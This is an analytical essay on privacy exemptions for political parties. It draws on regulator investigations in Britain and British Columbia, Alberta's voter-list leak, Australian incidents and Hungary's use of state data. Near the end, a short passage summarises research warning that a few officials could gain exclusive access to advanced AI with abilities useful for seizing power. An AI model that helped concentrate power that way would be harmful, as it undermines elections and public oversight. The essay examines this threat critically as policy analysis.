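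The parties' lawyers only touched on this argument. Levine warned that provincial regulators might pursue "their own particular agendas", and Allevato asked who the regulator would be. In principle, the argument is one of the stronger ones for an exemption, because it would apply even to a well-drafted national law.

Yet parties already answer to an independent regulator, the Commissioner of Canada Elections, whom Levine cited as proof that they have oversight. If parties can trust an independent officer to investigate their spending, it is hard to see why they could not trust one to oversee how they handle data. Perrault thought the Privacy Commissioner was best placed to do this but would have accepted another independent body.

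The strength of the objection that a government could misuse the privacy regulator depends heavily on how the regulator is appointed. Canada's Privacy Commissioner needs the approval of both houses of Parliament, after the government has consulted the party leaders. The objection carries more weight in Australia, where the government appoints the Information Commissioner without a parliamentary vote. Britain's government also chose its Information Commissioner, but the Commissioner's office fined the Conservatives while they were in power. That single modest fine is some evidence of independence, but it does not show how the office would behave under a government determined to misuse it.

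The danger is a reason to protect the regulator's independence and limit its powers during campaigns. An exemption also removes oversight of the governing party's own database.

### Parties are not businesses, and voters can punish them

The argument that commercial law doesn't suit politics is old in Canada. In October 2018, a legal adviser to the Liberal Party's national board told a House of Commons committee that PIPEDA, the federal commercial privacy law, "just doesn't make sense" for political activity (openparliament.ca, 2018). The party opposed being subject to it, The Logic reported in *Ottawa's new privacy laws fail to regulate political parties' vast data operations*.

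Levine explained more fully in 2026 why rules built around sales fit parties badly. A business can settle the terms of its relationship with a customer at the start, through a contract, but a party has no such contract. A party also has millions of interactions with the public per staff member, compared with tens of thousands for a business.

The lack of a contract could equally be a reason for stronger protection. Customers choose to deal with a shop, whereas voters end up in a party's database because they are on the electoral roll. A privacy law also doesn't have to be built around sales, as British law covers charities and public bodies as well as companies.

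The parties' suppliers must already follow commercial privacy rules. The Privacy and Access Council of Canada cites an OpenMedia count of more than 90 companies that work for Canadian parties at various levels of government and must comply with PIPEDA. A voter's record can therefore be legally protected while a contractor holds it and lose most of that protection when it reaches the party.

Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that used data harvested from Facebook. Levine reasonably argued that the worst offenders in that affair were companies, which commercial privacy law could already reach.

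Defenders of the exemption can also argue that voters can remove parties, a penalty businesses do not face. Conservative senator Denise Batters argued along these lines in a Senate of Canada debate, saying that the unelected Senate should defer to members of parliament who had just faced the voters. The House had approved the bill at second reading by 336 votes to 0.

Voters can only punish abuses they know about. In an Ipsos poll of 2,000 Canadians that Bennett cites, 70% did not know that federal parties are exempt from the privacy rules that bind many other organisations. The exemption was also not in the government's election platform, according to the Progressive Senate Group's *Third reading of Bill C-4*.

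Voters also need an alternative, and the unanimous vote left them none among the parties in the House. The federal Privacy Commissioner's office received a complaint about the parties in September 2019 but declined it in March 2021 for lack of jurisdiction (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). A party might still lose votes over a public scandal, but only after the harm had happened.

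### If parties already follow the rules

The parties also maintained that they already largely do what privacy law would require. MacKinnon's remark that the Liberals essentially comply with PIPEDA was one example. Allevato said the parties' policies followed the principles of privacy protection, and that the New Democrats had told the three complainants what information the party held on them. Wilson said the Conservatives notified people who were or might have been affected by a 2025 data breach. Levine said the Liberals had given people access to their data when asked.

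Parties weaken their case for exemption when they claim that they already follow the substance of privacy law, because a legal duty to do so would then change little for their volunteers or campaigns. A party that would find the duty a heavy burden must currently fall well short of what the law requires.

Both positions can be held together because proving compliance is itself a burden. Even a party that follows the rules would have to keep records, answer complaints, cooperate with investigators and risk a penalty for an honest mistake. Charities in British Columbia and Britain have the same obligations and risks, but they rarely face opponents with a reason to file complaints against them.

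MacKinnon's word "essentially" also allows for a large gap. PIPEDA gives people a right to see their information, which the Liberal and Conservative policies do not expressly grant. Levine said the Liberals do not formally offer access in every case because they want to prevent abuse.

A Canadian party could close this gap without waiting for Parliament. Section 446.4 lets a party accept provincial privacy law in its policy, and Rachel Pereira of the Privy Council Office told senators that parties were free to go beyond the minimum. A party that wrote a right of access into its policy would be legally bound to honour it.

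## The case for putting parties under ordinary privacy law

Canada's federal parties told senators in 2026 that they already did most of what privacy law requires, but no privacy regulator has the power to check. Regulators in Britain and British Columbia do have that power, and they have found parties handling voters' information in ways that voters had not agreed to and probably did not know about. In Alberta and Australia, where privacy regulators have no power over parties, similar evidence has emerged only through leaks and mistakes.

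Data regulators and civil-liberties groups conclude that parties should be subject to the same kind of privacy law as everyone else. In June 2026, 18 organisations and 20 experts made this case to Canada's party leaders in the CCLA's *Bring Federal Political Parties Under Canada's Privacy Laws*. They pointed out that hospitals, banks and school boards are under independent oversight when they hold sensitive data, but parties are not, even though they hold information on voters' religion, ethnicity and health. They asked Parliament to give voters rights to see, correct and delete their records, and to let the federal Privacy Commissioner investigate complaints.

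Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, has answered the objection that small parties could not cope with privacy law by noting that sole traders across Canada already obey it (Alberta OIPC, *Information and Privacy Commissioner notes that recent online poll indicates support*, 2026). McLeod proposed a law designed for elections, so parties would not be treated exactly like shops. It would be built on the principles common to Canadian privacy laws, and the existing commissioners would enforce it.

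### What British investigators found

Britain's Information Commissioner, then Elizabeth Denham, opened an investigation in May 2017 after press reports about Cambridge Analytica and the Brexit referendum. According to the ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), investigators contacted 172 organisations, concentrated on 30 of them and collected 700 terabytes of data. Much of the work concerned companies, but investigators also interviewed the main parties about how they obtained and used personal data.

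In its letters to 11 parties, including the Conservatives, Labour and Sinn Féin, the ICO warned that parties had bought marketing lists and lifestyle data without properly checking how the sellers had collected them. Parties had also guessed voters' ethnicity or age and added the guesses to electoral data, and had passed members' contact details to social media companies without explaining this properly. The ICO listed these concerns collectively, so it is unclear which party did what.

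One case from the investigation shows why a party should check the companies that sell it data. Emma's Diary, a service offering advice on pregnancy and babies, supplied more than a million records for Labour's use in the 2017 election. The service had not told parents that a political party might receive their details. The ICO fined the company behind the service £140,000 but did not fine Labour.

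UKIP appealed against a demand for information, and the Liberal Democrats appealed against a compulsory audit. A tribunal dismissed both appeals and called UKIP's earlier answers "brief, inadequate and, in some instances, possibly inaccurate". If a party can give a regulator inadequate answers even when the law requires it to respond properly, its voluntary assurance is weak evidence that it complies.

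The ICO audited seven parties between June and September 2019, according to Research Live's *ICO rules political parties must improve data practices*. The ICO classed 70% of its recommendations as urgent or high priority, though a recommendation does not prove a breach. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Demands Urgent Data Protection Changes from UK Parties* lists areas where parties may have been breaking the GDPR, including profiling, the use of social media and the legal grounds for using people's data. These audits are the best evidence available on how large parties handle data, because the parties could not refuse them.

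The ICO relied on voluntary improvement instead of penalties (HCR Law, *UK political parties told to improve data protection management*, 2020). Its oversight was also incomplete, as the ICO (2024) confirmed in response to an information request that it had not audited the Green Party of England and Wales in 2019 or since.

Denham told a parliamentary committee in October 2020 that the audits had improved how the parties handled data. The parties were also able to fight a general election in December 2019 while under scrutiny. Both points support the case for regulation. But in a later letter to the parties, the ICO warned that parties and members of parliament had exposed people's email addresses during local elections by making them visible to every recipient.

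### Privacy breaches are not proof of influence

The British investigation of the Cambridge Analytica case does not support the claim that data misuse swings elections, though some campaigners for reform cite the case as evidence for it. Elizabeth Denham, then the UK Information Commissioner, wrote in 2018 that it was impossible to say whether either side's data techniques had affected the result of the Brexit referendum.

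The ICO's final findings, in a letter to the same parliamentary committee (ICO, 2020), made the company look less capable. It had claimed to hold more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults, which Denham thought might have been an exaggeration. It built its models mostly with free, widely used software. The models had some success in predicting the traits of people whose data they were trained on, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the company's staff doubted its public statements. Denham also found that it had not worked on the referendum beyond some early enquiries about UKIP's data.

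The case for applying privacy law to parties does not depend on whether Cambridge Analytica's methods worked. An app with about 300,000 users collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never opened it. The people whose data was collected lost control of their information whether or not anyone changed their vote.

### Consent in British Columbia

McEvoy investigated British Columbia's three main parties after complaints during the 2017 election about stolen equipment, lost canvassing lists and parties keeping voter data after polling day. McEvoy's office asked each party to list the information it held, where the information came from, how long the party kept it and who else received it.

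McEvoy accepted the parties' answers and did not audit their databases, so the findings rest largely on what the parties were willing to describe. A full audit might have found more. The investigation also covered only the parties' central offices, not their local associations or candidates.

Even so, McEvoy concluded that parties were generally collecting too much information without proper consent. The province's law allows implied consent, but only if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person. McEvoy gave the example of a customer who leaves a phone number with a dry cleaner to get a call when the clothes are ready. Likewise, a voter who tells a canvasser that they support the party can expect the canvasser to write it down, but has not agreed to let the canvasser observe and note their ethnicity or religion. Nor can a voter consent on behalf of another adult in the house.

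The same test ruled out much of the parties' online work. A person who likes a party's post has not consented to the party collecting their information, IT World Canada reported. Using a voter's data to predict their ethnicity, gender or age probably needs consent too. McEvoy also thought parties were unlikely to have consent to send voters' details to Facebook to find similar people.

All three parties met the basic technical requirements for security, though McEvoy wanted better training for volunteers and, for some parties, regular checks on who had used the database. The British Columbia findings are therefore much stronger evidence that parties neglect consent than that they neglect security.

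In 2022 the three parties signed a voluntary code of practice. By the time the legislature dissolved for the 2026 election, two newer parties that were not original signatories, the Conservative Party of BC and OneBC, also held official party status. In October the province's civil-liberties association wrote to the regulators to ask about the code's status (BCCLA, *2026 update on Political Campaign Activity Code of Practice*, 2026). The province's privacy act applies to a new party from the start, even if the party has not signed the code and can ignore it.

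Canada's federal Privacy Commissioner could do little more than review what the federal parties chose to publish. The office compared five parties' privacy policies with ten standard privacy principles and found that none met all ten, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Privacy czar finds gaps in federal party policies on personal information*. The parties treated contact with a voter as implied consent, and none stated how long it kept the data.

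### When the contractor is covered and the party is not

Defenders of the exemption argue that the worst abuses came from companies, which the law already covers. The Canadian investigation of AggregateIQ tests that argument. AggregateIQ, a small company in Victoria, British Columbia, built software and placed online advertisements for campaigns in Canada, Britain and the United States. The federal and provincial commissioners jointly questioned its principals under oath and searched its devices.

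The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of AggregateIQ Data Services Ltd* (2019) found that, for most campaigns, AggregateIQ either used people's data in ways their consent did not cover or did not know whether they had consented. Supporters of Vote Leave, the official campaign for Brexit, had not adequately consented to the company giving their details to Facebook to advertise to them and find similar people. For American campaigns, AggregateIQ had not tried to find out whether anyone had consented. Its work for Canadian campaigns was better, but in some cases people could not have expected their data to be used for social media advertising and analysis.

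The company's security was also poor. An outsider got into its online code repository, which also held passwords and encryption keys, putting the personal information of more than 35 million people at risk. The company reported the breach to the provincial commissioner and later accepted all the recommendations.

The investigation shows that regulators can reach a party's suppliers, but also that regulating only the suppliers has limits, because the commissioners drew no conclusions about the campaigns that hired AggregateIQ. When the findings came out, McEvoy told BIV (2019) that "political parties are hungry to get information about voters." A contractor usually has no contact with voters, so it must rely on whatever consent its client obtained. If the client is a federal party with no legal duty to obtain consent, the contractor has to check for consent that the party may never have asked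 for.

### A public body that broke the rules

Privacy law can also restrain those who write it. In 2023 the European Commission advertised on X to build support in the Netherlands for its bill on detecting child sexual abuse material online. It set the ads to exclude people interested in subjects such as Brexit, Marine Le Pen and Christianity. The privacy group noyb complained that the Commission was sorting people by their political and religious views.

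In December 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's institutions, found that the Commission had unlawfully processed personal data, including data on political opinions. The Supervisor reprimanded the Commission but did not fine it. The Commission had proposed the law that now bans profiling based on political opinions in online political advertising.

The campaign promoted a bill rather than a candidate, and the sanction was light. But an independent body still investigated a governing institution and published an adverse finding, which no privacy regulator in Australia can do to a registered party.

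Some of the more recent enforcement has come from voters. The case against Reform UK that is now going to trial relies on rights of access and objection that Australians do not have against their parties.

### How Alberta's voter list got out

In the summer of 2025, Elections Alberta lawfully gave the Republican Party of Alberta, which favours independence, the list of 2.9 million Albertans that appeared online in 2026. Provincial law allows a party to use the list only to communicate with voters, recruit members and seek donations, according to Global News.

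By the following spring, the Centurion Project, a separatist group, had the list but no right to it. The group wanted to identify supporters ahead of an expected referendum on independence, and it put the list in a searchable online database that required no proof of identity. Anyone with the link could look up the home addresses of politicians, judges, prosecutors and journalists, as Global News reported, and of people hiding from abusive partners.

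Elections Alberta could trace the leak because it plants distinctive names in each copy of the list it hands out. According to its *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026), the agency received credible information on 27 April, ordered the group to stop on 28 April and delivered the order in person at one of the group's meetings on 29 April. On 30 April it obtained an injunction, and the database went offline within hours. By then the database had been accessible for nearly a month, according to OpenMedia's *Joint Letter to the Government of Alberta* (2026).

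Nobody knows how many people have the leaked Alberta voter list. Elections Alberta first counted 23 people with full copies and another 545 who had used the database. In May it revised the figures to 21 full copies among 566 people who had received orders to stop. But its names came from the Centurion Project, and it warned that the group might not have listed everyone, according to rdnewsNOW's *Scope of access to leaked Alberta voter list may be incomplete* (2026).

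It is also unclear how the list left the party. The Republican Party told the Western Standard that it had given access to vendors hired for party business, as the Election Act allows, and had withdrawn it after learning of the alleged misuse. The Centurion Project's leader, David Parker, said the group had relied on a third party for the data.

### Who could investigate the party

The investigation by Alberta's privacy commissioner, McLeod, covers only the Centurion Project. According to the Alberta OIPC's *Office of the Alberta Information and Privacy Commissioner issues notice of investigation* (2026), McLeod is examining whether the group had authority to collect, use and disclose the data, whether it kept the data secure and whether it had to notify the people affected. McLeod can demand the group's records within ten days and order it to comply with the law.

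McLeod cannot do the same to the party, because Alberta's privacy act exempts it. Yet some of the most useful questions are about the party, including how it chose its vendors, whether it limited what they could copy, and when it learned that something had gone wrong.

Elections Alberta can investigate a party only if it has "reasonable grounds to believe an offence has occurred". The government raised the threshold to that level in 2025. At the time, Gordon McClure, the chief electoral officer, warned legislators that complainants would in practice have to complete an investigation themselves before the agency could begin one. In Elections Alberta's *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026), McClure said the change had affected this case. The justice minister's office called it "completely inaccurate" to blame the law for the delay.

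The delay may have mattered. The opposition New Democrats said they told police about the database on 17 April, the day after the group demonstrated it at an online meeting and ten days before Elections Alberta says it received credible information. A privacy commissioner can open an investigation to check compliance without first having evidence of an offence. McClure supported McLeod's call for a law to protect the personal information that parties hold.

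The investigations by Elections Alberta, McLeod and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police were all announced by early May. Several were still open in December (Farrell, 2026, *Alberta’s elections agency calls for stricter voter list changes, more authority*). The government has since restricted who can receive the list. A proposed class action accuses the government, Elections Alberta and the Republican Party of failing to protect the data (Farrell, 2026, *Lawsuit filed over voter privacy breach affecting almost three million Albertans*). No judge has yet tested the allegations or allowed the case to proceed as a class action.

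In an earlier, smaller case, Alberta's election commissioner found in March 2026 that a minister, Dale Nally, had broken election law by accessing a list of electors while responding to a petition to remove Nally from office. The commissioner considered the rules ambiguous and closed the file without a penalty, according to rdnewsNOW's *Service Alberta Minister Dale Nally breached election law, investigation finds* (2026).

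### Would privacy law have prevented the leak?

OpenMedia and its co-signatories probably overstated the case when they told the Alberta government that extending the privacy act to parties was the most important step it could take to prevent a repeat. Misusing the list was already an offence, with an administrative penalty of up to $100,000 or, on conviction, up to a year in prison. Someone willing to break that law might not have been deterred by another. Parties in British Columbia lost canvassing lists in 2017 even though the province's privacy act applied to them.

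The act would more plausibly have changed what happened before and after the leak. Before it, the party would have had a duty to take reasonable security measures, including when it gave vendors access. Afterwards, McLeod could have demanded the party's records and ordered it to notify the people affected, who instead learned of the leak from public announcements and the news. The act would also have protected anything the party had added to the list. The harm could have been worse if the leaked file had included predictions about each voter's views on independence.

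### What surfaced in Australia

Trumpet of Patriots, a party backed by the mining businessman Clive Palmer, suffered a ransomware attack in 2025. The attackers compromised a server that held data including people's banking records and employment histories. The party said it did not keep a record of everyone whose data was on the server and that it was "impracticable to notify individuals".

Digital Rights Watch argues that the Privacy Act would have required the party to notify people, although the Act allows an organisation that cannot practicably contact those affected to publish and publicise a statement instead. More importantly, under the Act the regulator could have examined whether contacting people really was impracticable, whether the party had secured the server, and why it was holding banking records without knowing whose they were.

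In April 2025 the Liberal Party accidentally exposed part of its data system. People who tried to unsubscribe from its emails reached a web form that displayed their name, birthday, gender and email address. The form also showed fields that the party had not meant them to see, with labels including "Strong Liberal", "Predicted Chinese" and "Predicted Jewish". These fields were empty, so the form did not reveal the party's prediction about anyone, but it showed that the system had a place for guesses about voters' ethnicity and religion. Regulators in Britain and British Columbia had worried about the same kind of guess.

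No Australian regulator could ask the party how many voters it had classified in this way, how accurate the guesses were or what it used them for. Australians also know little about who can see the files. The Age reported that members of the Plymouth Brethren Christian Church volunteering for the Liberals had used the party's voter database, Feedback, to phone about a million people. Volunteers acting with a party's authority share its exemption, so voters had no right under the Privacy Act to object.

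Leaks like these do not show that exempt parties are more careless than other organisations. Companies with strict legal duties lose data too, and nobody can compare the rates because exempt parties do not have to report breaches. The evidence on consent is firmer. Two regulators, working separately under different laws, found parties collecting and inferring sensitive information without adequate permission, and the Liberal web form suggests that at least one exempt party built its system to do the same.

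### What voters say

Ipsos polled 2,000 Canadians in April 2026 for OpenMedia, FIPA and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, all of which campaign to end the exemption. Ipsos found that 80% wanted federal parties to follow the same privacy rules as businesses and public bodies, and 10% disagreed. Most also wanted the right to see the information parties held about them (84%) and to correct or delete it (85%). Only 5% favoured letting parties write and enforce their own policies without outside oversight.

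Campaigners have not always reported these figures consistently, though the difference hardly affects the conclusion. OpenMedia's letter to the Alberta government put support for letting parties write their own rules at 10%. The CCLA's letter put it at 5%, and gave 10% as the share who opposed equal treatment.

Among Canadians surveyed, 33% trusted federal parties with personal information, the lowest share for any body they rated and just below the 34% who trusted large private companies. Only 52% trusted independent privacy commissioners, whom campaigners want to put in charge.

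In a second poll, commissioned by FIPA, Ipsos surveyed 801 Albertans online between 22 and 26 May, a few weeks after the leak became public. McLeod reported substantial support for stronger safeguards and a rejection of self-regulation by parties. Because the leak was still in the news, this poll is a weaker guide to lasting opinion than the national one, which Ipsos carried out in the month before most Canadians had heard of the Centurion Project.

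Australia's regulator commissioned a survey of about 1,900 adults in 2023. According to Digital Rights Watch, 82% thought parties should be subject to the same privacy laws as corporations. The regulator has opposed the exemption since Parliament created it, so it was not a neutral sponsor either. But the two national surveys, three years apart and in different countries, produced almost the same result.

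People can easily agree with questions like these, because equal rules sound fair and the questions mention no downside, such as fewer visits from volunteers. Most Canadians in the Ipsos poll had not known that the exemption existed, so many were giving an opinion on something they had just learned about. The polls show that few people defend the exemption once they hear of it, but they do not show that many would change their vote over it.

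## The case that exemptions and advanced AI protect those in power

If few voters would change their vote over the party exemption, the parties that benefit from it can safely keep it. Some critics fear that the exemption could also lead to entrenchment, in which those in office gain a lasting advantage that makes them harder to vote out and doesn't come from voters' judgment of them.

The argument is that people in office hold more data on voters than their challengers do, AI makes that data more useful, the exemption hides how they use it, and the people who benefit write the law. A governing party could widen its lead by adding data that the state collects, or by getting stronger AI than its opponents. Different writers have made different parts of this argument, and some parts have better evidence than others. Here, a claim is documented if someone has observed it happening, plausible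 if the mechanism makes sense but nobody has measured it, and conjectural if it depends on events that nobody has yet seen.

### Who gets the data, and when

Canada's Chief Electoral Officer sends members of parliament an updated list of electors for their district every year, and registered parties can request lists. Members and parties may use the lists to communicate with voters, seek donations and recruit supporters, according to Bennett's *Brief to the Senate Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs*. An independent challenger gets the list only after the election has been called and their candidacy is confirmed. In 2025 an independent had at most about five weeks to use the list, while a sitting member could have had the names for years.

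Australia also gives the electoral roll to registered parties and sitting members between elections, but independent challengers generally have to wait until they are candidates. Britain has a similar rule, even though British parties must obey data protection law. This inequality comes from election law, so ending a party exemption would not remove it.

Sitting members also have publicly paid staff, who learn a good deal about the constituents they help. The political scientist Eitan Hersh found in *Hacking the Electorate*, a 2015 study of campaign data, that US congressional offices have widely adopted the databases that campaigns use. When someone asks a member of Congress for help, the office often links the request to the same record that campaigns use to target voters.

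A Liberal strategist told the ABC, Australia's national broadcaster, that parties there similarly log constituents' calls to their MP, according to Digital Rights Watch. Labor's database, Campaign Central, gives voters a "persuadability score", and a Labor insider said that someone with a high score might get "more calls from the MP". In 2016, Australian newspapers reported that Liberal members were using publicly funded parliamentary allowances to pay Parakeelia, a company the party owned, for its voter database software.

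Established parties can also draw on years of canvassing records, or decades in the case of the US Republicans. Their advantage over independents and new parties is documented. A governing party's advantage over the main opposition is smaller, because the opposition has its own members, staff and long-standing database. But in any one district, only the incumbent has an office that constituents write to for help.

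### AI and the value of a voter's record

A legislator's office might hold notes on 5,000 constituents who have asked for help. Before language models, its staff might have had time to write only a dozen versions of a follow-up letter, so most of the detail in the notes went unused. With a model, they can draft 5,000 letters, each about the recipient's own pension or bus route. A challenger can use the same model, but has little to work with if they have only the electoral roll. The incumbent's additional data therefore matters more as drafting letters takes less time.

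Bennett expects AI to make it easier to combine polls with social media data to find swing districts and persuadable voters.

This part of the argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that AI has widened the gap between campaigns with detailed voter files and those without. The argument also depends on tailored letters persuading people better than good general ones, which researchers dispute.

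Using the data could also backfire. Matt Hatfield of OpenMedia predicted that AI would soon be able to target people by their individual characteristics, and that some party would go too far and have it "massively blow up on them", as Schofield (2024) reports in *Federal political parties collecting sensitive voter data in a regulatory void*. If Hatfield is right, an incumbent who uses a voter database carelessly could lose votes.

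### What rivals and regulators cannot see

Parties police each other in many areas of politics. If a party overspends, its opponents can study its published accounts and complain to the election authority. They can seldom check a rival's voter database in this way. Bennett's brief describes the Canadian parties' systems as "entirely opaque" and finds no clear process for investigating complaints about them. In the EU, by contrast, a party can ask how a rival targeted its online political advertisements.

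Exemptions have been documented to keep these files hidden. It is plausible, but not documented, that this helps incumbents in particular. Secrecy probably matters most where the campaign uses information from a member's office work. An auditor can check whether a parliamentary allowance paid for software, but in Australia nobody outside the party can check whether a letter about a disability benefit changed the writer's persuadability score.

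Digital Rights Watch quotes the OAIC's warning that the exemption's effect on political transparency may damage Australia's representative democracy. The OAIC does not claim to have observed such damage. Large opposition parties may also be reluctant to expose an incumbent's files, because their own would face the same scrutiny.

### Politicians who write their own data laws

*The Policy Roots of Elite Perceptions*, a chapter of Hersh (2015), describes American voter records as "useful by design". For example, nearly every state makes voters' ages public, and campaigns use them. To check whether someone is old enough to vote, officials only need to know that they are at least 18. A date of birth also helps to confirm identity, but officials could use it for this without publishing it.

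Barack Obama's 2008 campaign wanted to mobilise young people. Because it knew individuals' ages, it could look for women in their twenties in rural areas and young African Americans in cities, when it might otherwise have concentrated on college towns.

Hersh found evidence that politicians had passed laws to collect personal data explicitly so that campaigns could use it. In the book's *Conclusion* (2015), Hersh calls this a conflict of interest that is open to abuse, because the same people run the administration and seek re-election. Challengers can often use the data these laws make available too, so the finding is stronger evidence that politicians shape data law for their campaigns than that they shape it against their opponents.

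Katz and Mair (1995) offered a theory of why rival parties might cooperate. In *Changing Models of Party Organization and Party Democracy*, they argued that a new type of party had emerged, the "cartel party". As people became less involved in parties and campaigns became more expensive, parties turned to the state for money. The parties in office set the rules for that money and often tied it to past election results, which helped existing parties and made it harder for new ones to start. Losing an election also did parties less harm, because they kept their subsidies and access to broadcasting. Rival parties therefore shared an interest in keeping the system going, much as companies in a cartel share an interest in high prices.

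Bennett applies the idea to Canada, describing the main federal parties' united resistance to privacy rules as "cartel-like behavior". According to the brief, they resist because limits on personal data would restrict a resource that helped bring them to power. An analysis published by McMaster University says the parties jointly fought the British Columbia case and then "banded together" to change the law. The Greens, a much smaller party, support extending privacy law to parties, as the theory would predict for a party outside the cartel.

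The beneficiaries wrote these rules, and in Canada they did so together, but their motive is harder to establish. Parties that sincerely believed privacy law would drive away volunteers would have voted the same way. Australia's Parliament has kept its exemption since 2000, even though the Australian Law Reform Commission recommended removing it in 2008. Either inertia or self-interest could explain that.

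The theory also does poorly at predicting which countries have exemptions. Katz and Mair expected cartels to be most developed in countries such as Austria, Germany and Sweden, which combined generous state funding with a tradition of cooperation between parties. Parties in all three must now obey the GDPR, while Australia and Canada, where politics is more adversarial, have exemptions. One possible reason is that EU law leaves national parties less room to exempt themselves. In 2018, Spain's parties tried to give themselves wider powers to collect data on voters' political opinions, but the Constitutional Court struck the provision down.

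Even where the theory fits, it describes a cartel that protects established parties from newcomers, not one that entrenches the government. The cartel's members can still defeat each other. Canada's New Democrats resisted privacy law alongside the two larger parties, but fell from 25 seats in 2021 to 7 in 2025. Katz and Mair also thought that a cartel creates its own opposition, because new parties can win support by attacking the "cosy" arrangements between the old ones. They gave the example of Canada's Reform Party, which had campaigned to "break the mould".

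### State data in Hungary

Human Rights Watch's *Trapped in a Web* (2022) studied Hungary's April 2022 election, which gave the governing party, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's Fidesz, a fourth consecutive term. It drew on technical analysis and interviews with 35 people, including nine whose data had been misused by campaigns. It found that Fidesz's campaign messages had reached people through data they had given the state to register for a Covid vaccine, claim tax benefits or belong to a professional association with compulsory membership.

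Opposition parties built voter databases too, and Human Rights Watch criticised them for a lack of transparency. But they had to gather their data through petitions, signature drives, private campaign companies and Facebook. The researchers found no evidence that the opposition's handling of data made the election unfair.

Hungary had no party exemption, and the GDPR's limits on reusing data applied and should have prevented this reuse. Human Rights Watch blamed the ruling party's control of the bodies meant to enforce the law, and urged the European Commission to take legal action over the data regulator's lack of independence. The case is therefore evidence about captured regulators rather than exemptions.

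An exemption could still make similar abuse easier to hide. If an Australian department gave a party its benefit records, the regulator could investigate the department but could not use the Privacy Act to search the party's database for those records. A governing party's use of state data in its campaign is documented in Hungary but remains conjectural for Australia and Canada.

Human Rights Watch did not claim that the data had decided the 2022 result. The next election, in April 2026, showed how far such advantages can fail. Fidesz still had most of them. Observers from ODIHR, the election-observing office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and from PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, reported that the parties had not competed on an equal footing. ODIHR also found that the misuse of voters' personal data had helped to blur the line between state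 and party (ODIHR, 2026). Since 2022, the government had abolished limits on campaign spending, changed constituency boundaries and increased subsidies for parliamentary groups, according to the Hungarian research institute Political Capital (2026).

The opposition party Tisza, meanwhile, suffered from a data leak. In the autumn of 2025, a file of about 200,000 rows linked to its app appeared online, with names, phone numbers and home addresses. Somebody turned the leaked data into an interactive map, which Mediaworks newspapers published, according to Portfolio's *Egy éve nyomoznak a Tisza Világ adatszivárgás-ügyben, de gyanúsított továbbra sincs* (2026). A year later, police still had no suspect for the leak.

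Some civil servants lost their jobs because they had downloaded the app. Népszava's *Gyanúsítottként hallgatták ki Tuzson Bence korábbi államtitkárát* (2026) reports that police have questioned a former state secretary at the justice ministry on suspicion of approving the dismissals. A leaked list of supporters can do more damage to an opposition party than to a governing one, because the government employs some of the people on it.

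Fidesz still lost heavily. Tisza won 55.3% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, while Fidesz won 36.7% and 52 seats, 83 fewer than in 2022, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a review by the activist network D-Hub. D-Hub attributes much of Tisza's win to organising on the ground. The party's leader, Péter Magyar, visited more than 700 towns and villages, and it had about 2,500 local groups. D-Hub also judges that Orbán's AI-made campaign material failed to persuade, and notes that Magyar used little AI content. D-Hub supported the winning side, so its account of the result is more reliable than its explanation of the causes.

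The defeat shows that a governing party with state data, more money and a friendly press can lose, but Fidesz might have lost by more without the data.

In August 2026 Zoltán Tanács, a minister in the new Tisza government, said that a data-processing contract between Fidesz and a government service centre proved that the party had had access to the personal data of people in the Gondosóra programme, which gives older people emergency alarms (Népszava, *Tanács Zoltán*, 2026). Mánya's *Vizsgálatot kér a NAIH-tól a kormány a Gondosóra adatkezelési ügyében* (2026) reports that in September the government asked the data regulator to establish who had used the data and for what. The accusation comes from a political opponent, and a contract alone does not show how the party used the data. Tisza now controls the same state records and has enough seats to amend the constitution.

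### Stronger AI for those in office

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a handful of people could gain exclusive access to the most capable AI systems. They focus on abilities useful for seizing power, including weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber attack. If AI systems began to improve themselves, one developer could move far ahead of the rest. Its executives, or the senior officials who controlled it, would then have capabilities that nobody else could match.

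The argument is about coups, which bypass elections, so applying it to campaigns extends it. In a milder version, a government might get an advanced system before the public does, through a defence contract, and ministers' advisers might use it to plan their campaign. A government could also press a developer to refuse service to its opponents. Neither would require a party exemption, but an exemption would make it harder to discover that a party had fed voter data into such a system.

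This is the most speculative part of the argument. Campaigns on all sides can buy commercial AI models, and many democracies forbid using government resources for party campaigning. A government that broke such a ban would usually need officials to cooperate, and any of them might expose it. But such rules are weak when the ruling party controls the people who enforce them, as in Hungary.

### Challengers have the exemption too

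One objection is that an exemption for all registered parties favours none of them. Trumpet of Patriots, which won no seats at Australia's 2025 election, has the same exemption from the Privacy Act as the governing Labor Party.

An exemption that applies equally to all parties can still favor some of them, because a party with little data gains little from the freedom to use it. Bennett argues that a privacy law would slow the competition for ever more detailed data, which typically benefits larger and better-resourced parties. But the best-resourced party is not always the one in power. Canada's Conservatives have been in opposition since 2015, yet they have raised more money than the governing Liberals in most of those years.

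The objection is therefore strong against the claim that exemptions protect a government from the main opposition party, but much weaker when the claim is about independents, because in Australia they share the exemption only if they already hold a seat.

### Would AI help poorer campaigns most?

AI can do the work of copywriters, designers and data analysts. Campaigns that could never afford such staff gain more from a cheap substitute than rich campaigns that have long employed them. On this view, AI should help challengers catch up.

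Hersh's research adds to this objection. Commercial data was comparatively poor at predicting what campaigns wanted to know about voters, and even sophisticated campaigns relied mainly on public records. A challenger with those records and a language model might therefore have most of what it needs.

This may apply less outside the United States. Some American states publish voters' party affiliation or race, from which campaigns can learn a great deal. The Australian and Canadian rolls include neither, so parties there have to learn people's views by canvassing, and a private file built over years should be more useful. Hersh was also writing in 2015, before campaigns could use language models to analyze thousands of untidy canvassing notes.

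AI can make campaign writing cheaper, but challengers must still pay for postage and advertising, and a challenger who gets the electoral roll five weeks before polling day has little time to use it. Whether AI narrows or widens the gap between incumbents and challengers probably depends on how much useful data challengers can get, and how early. Both outcomes are plausible, and there is little direct evidence for either.

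### Incumbents with rich data still lose

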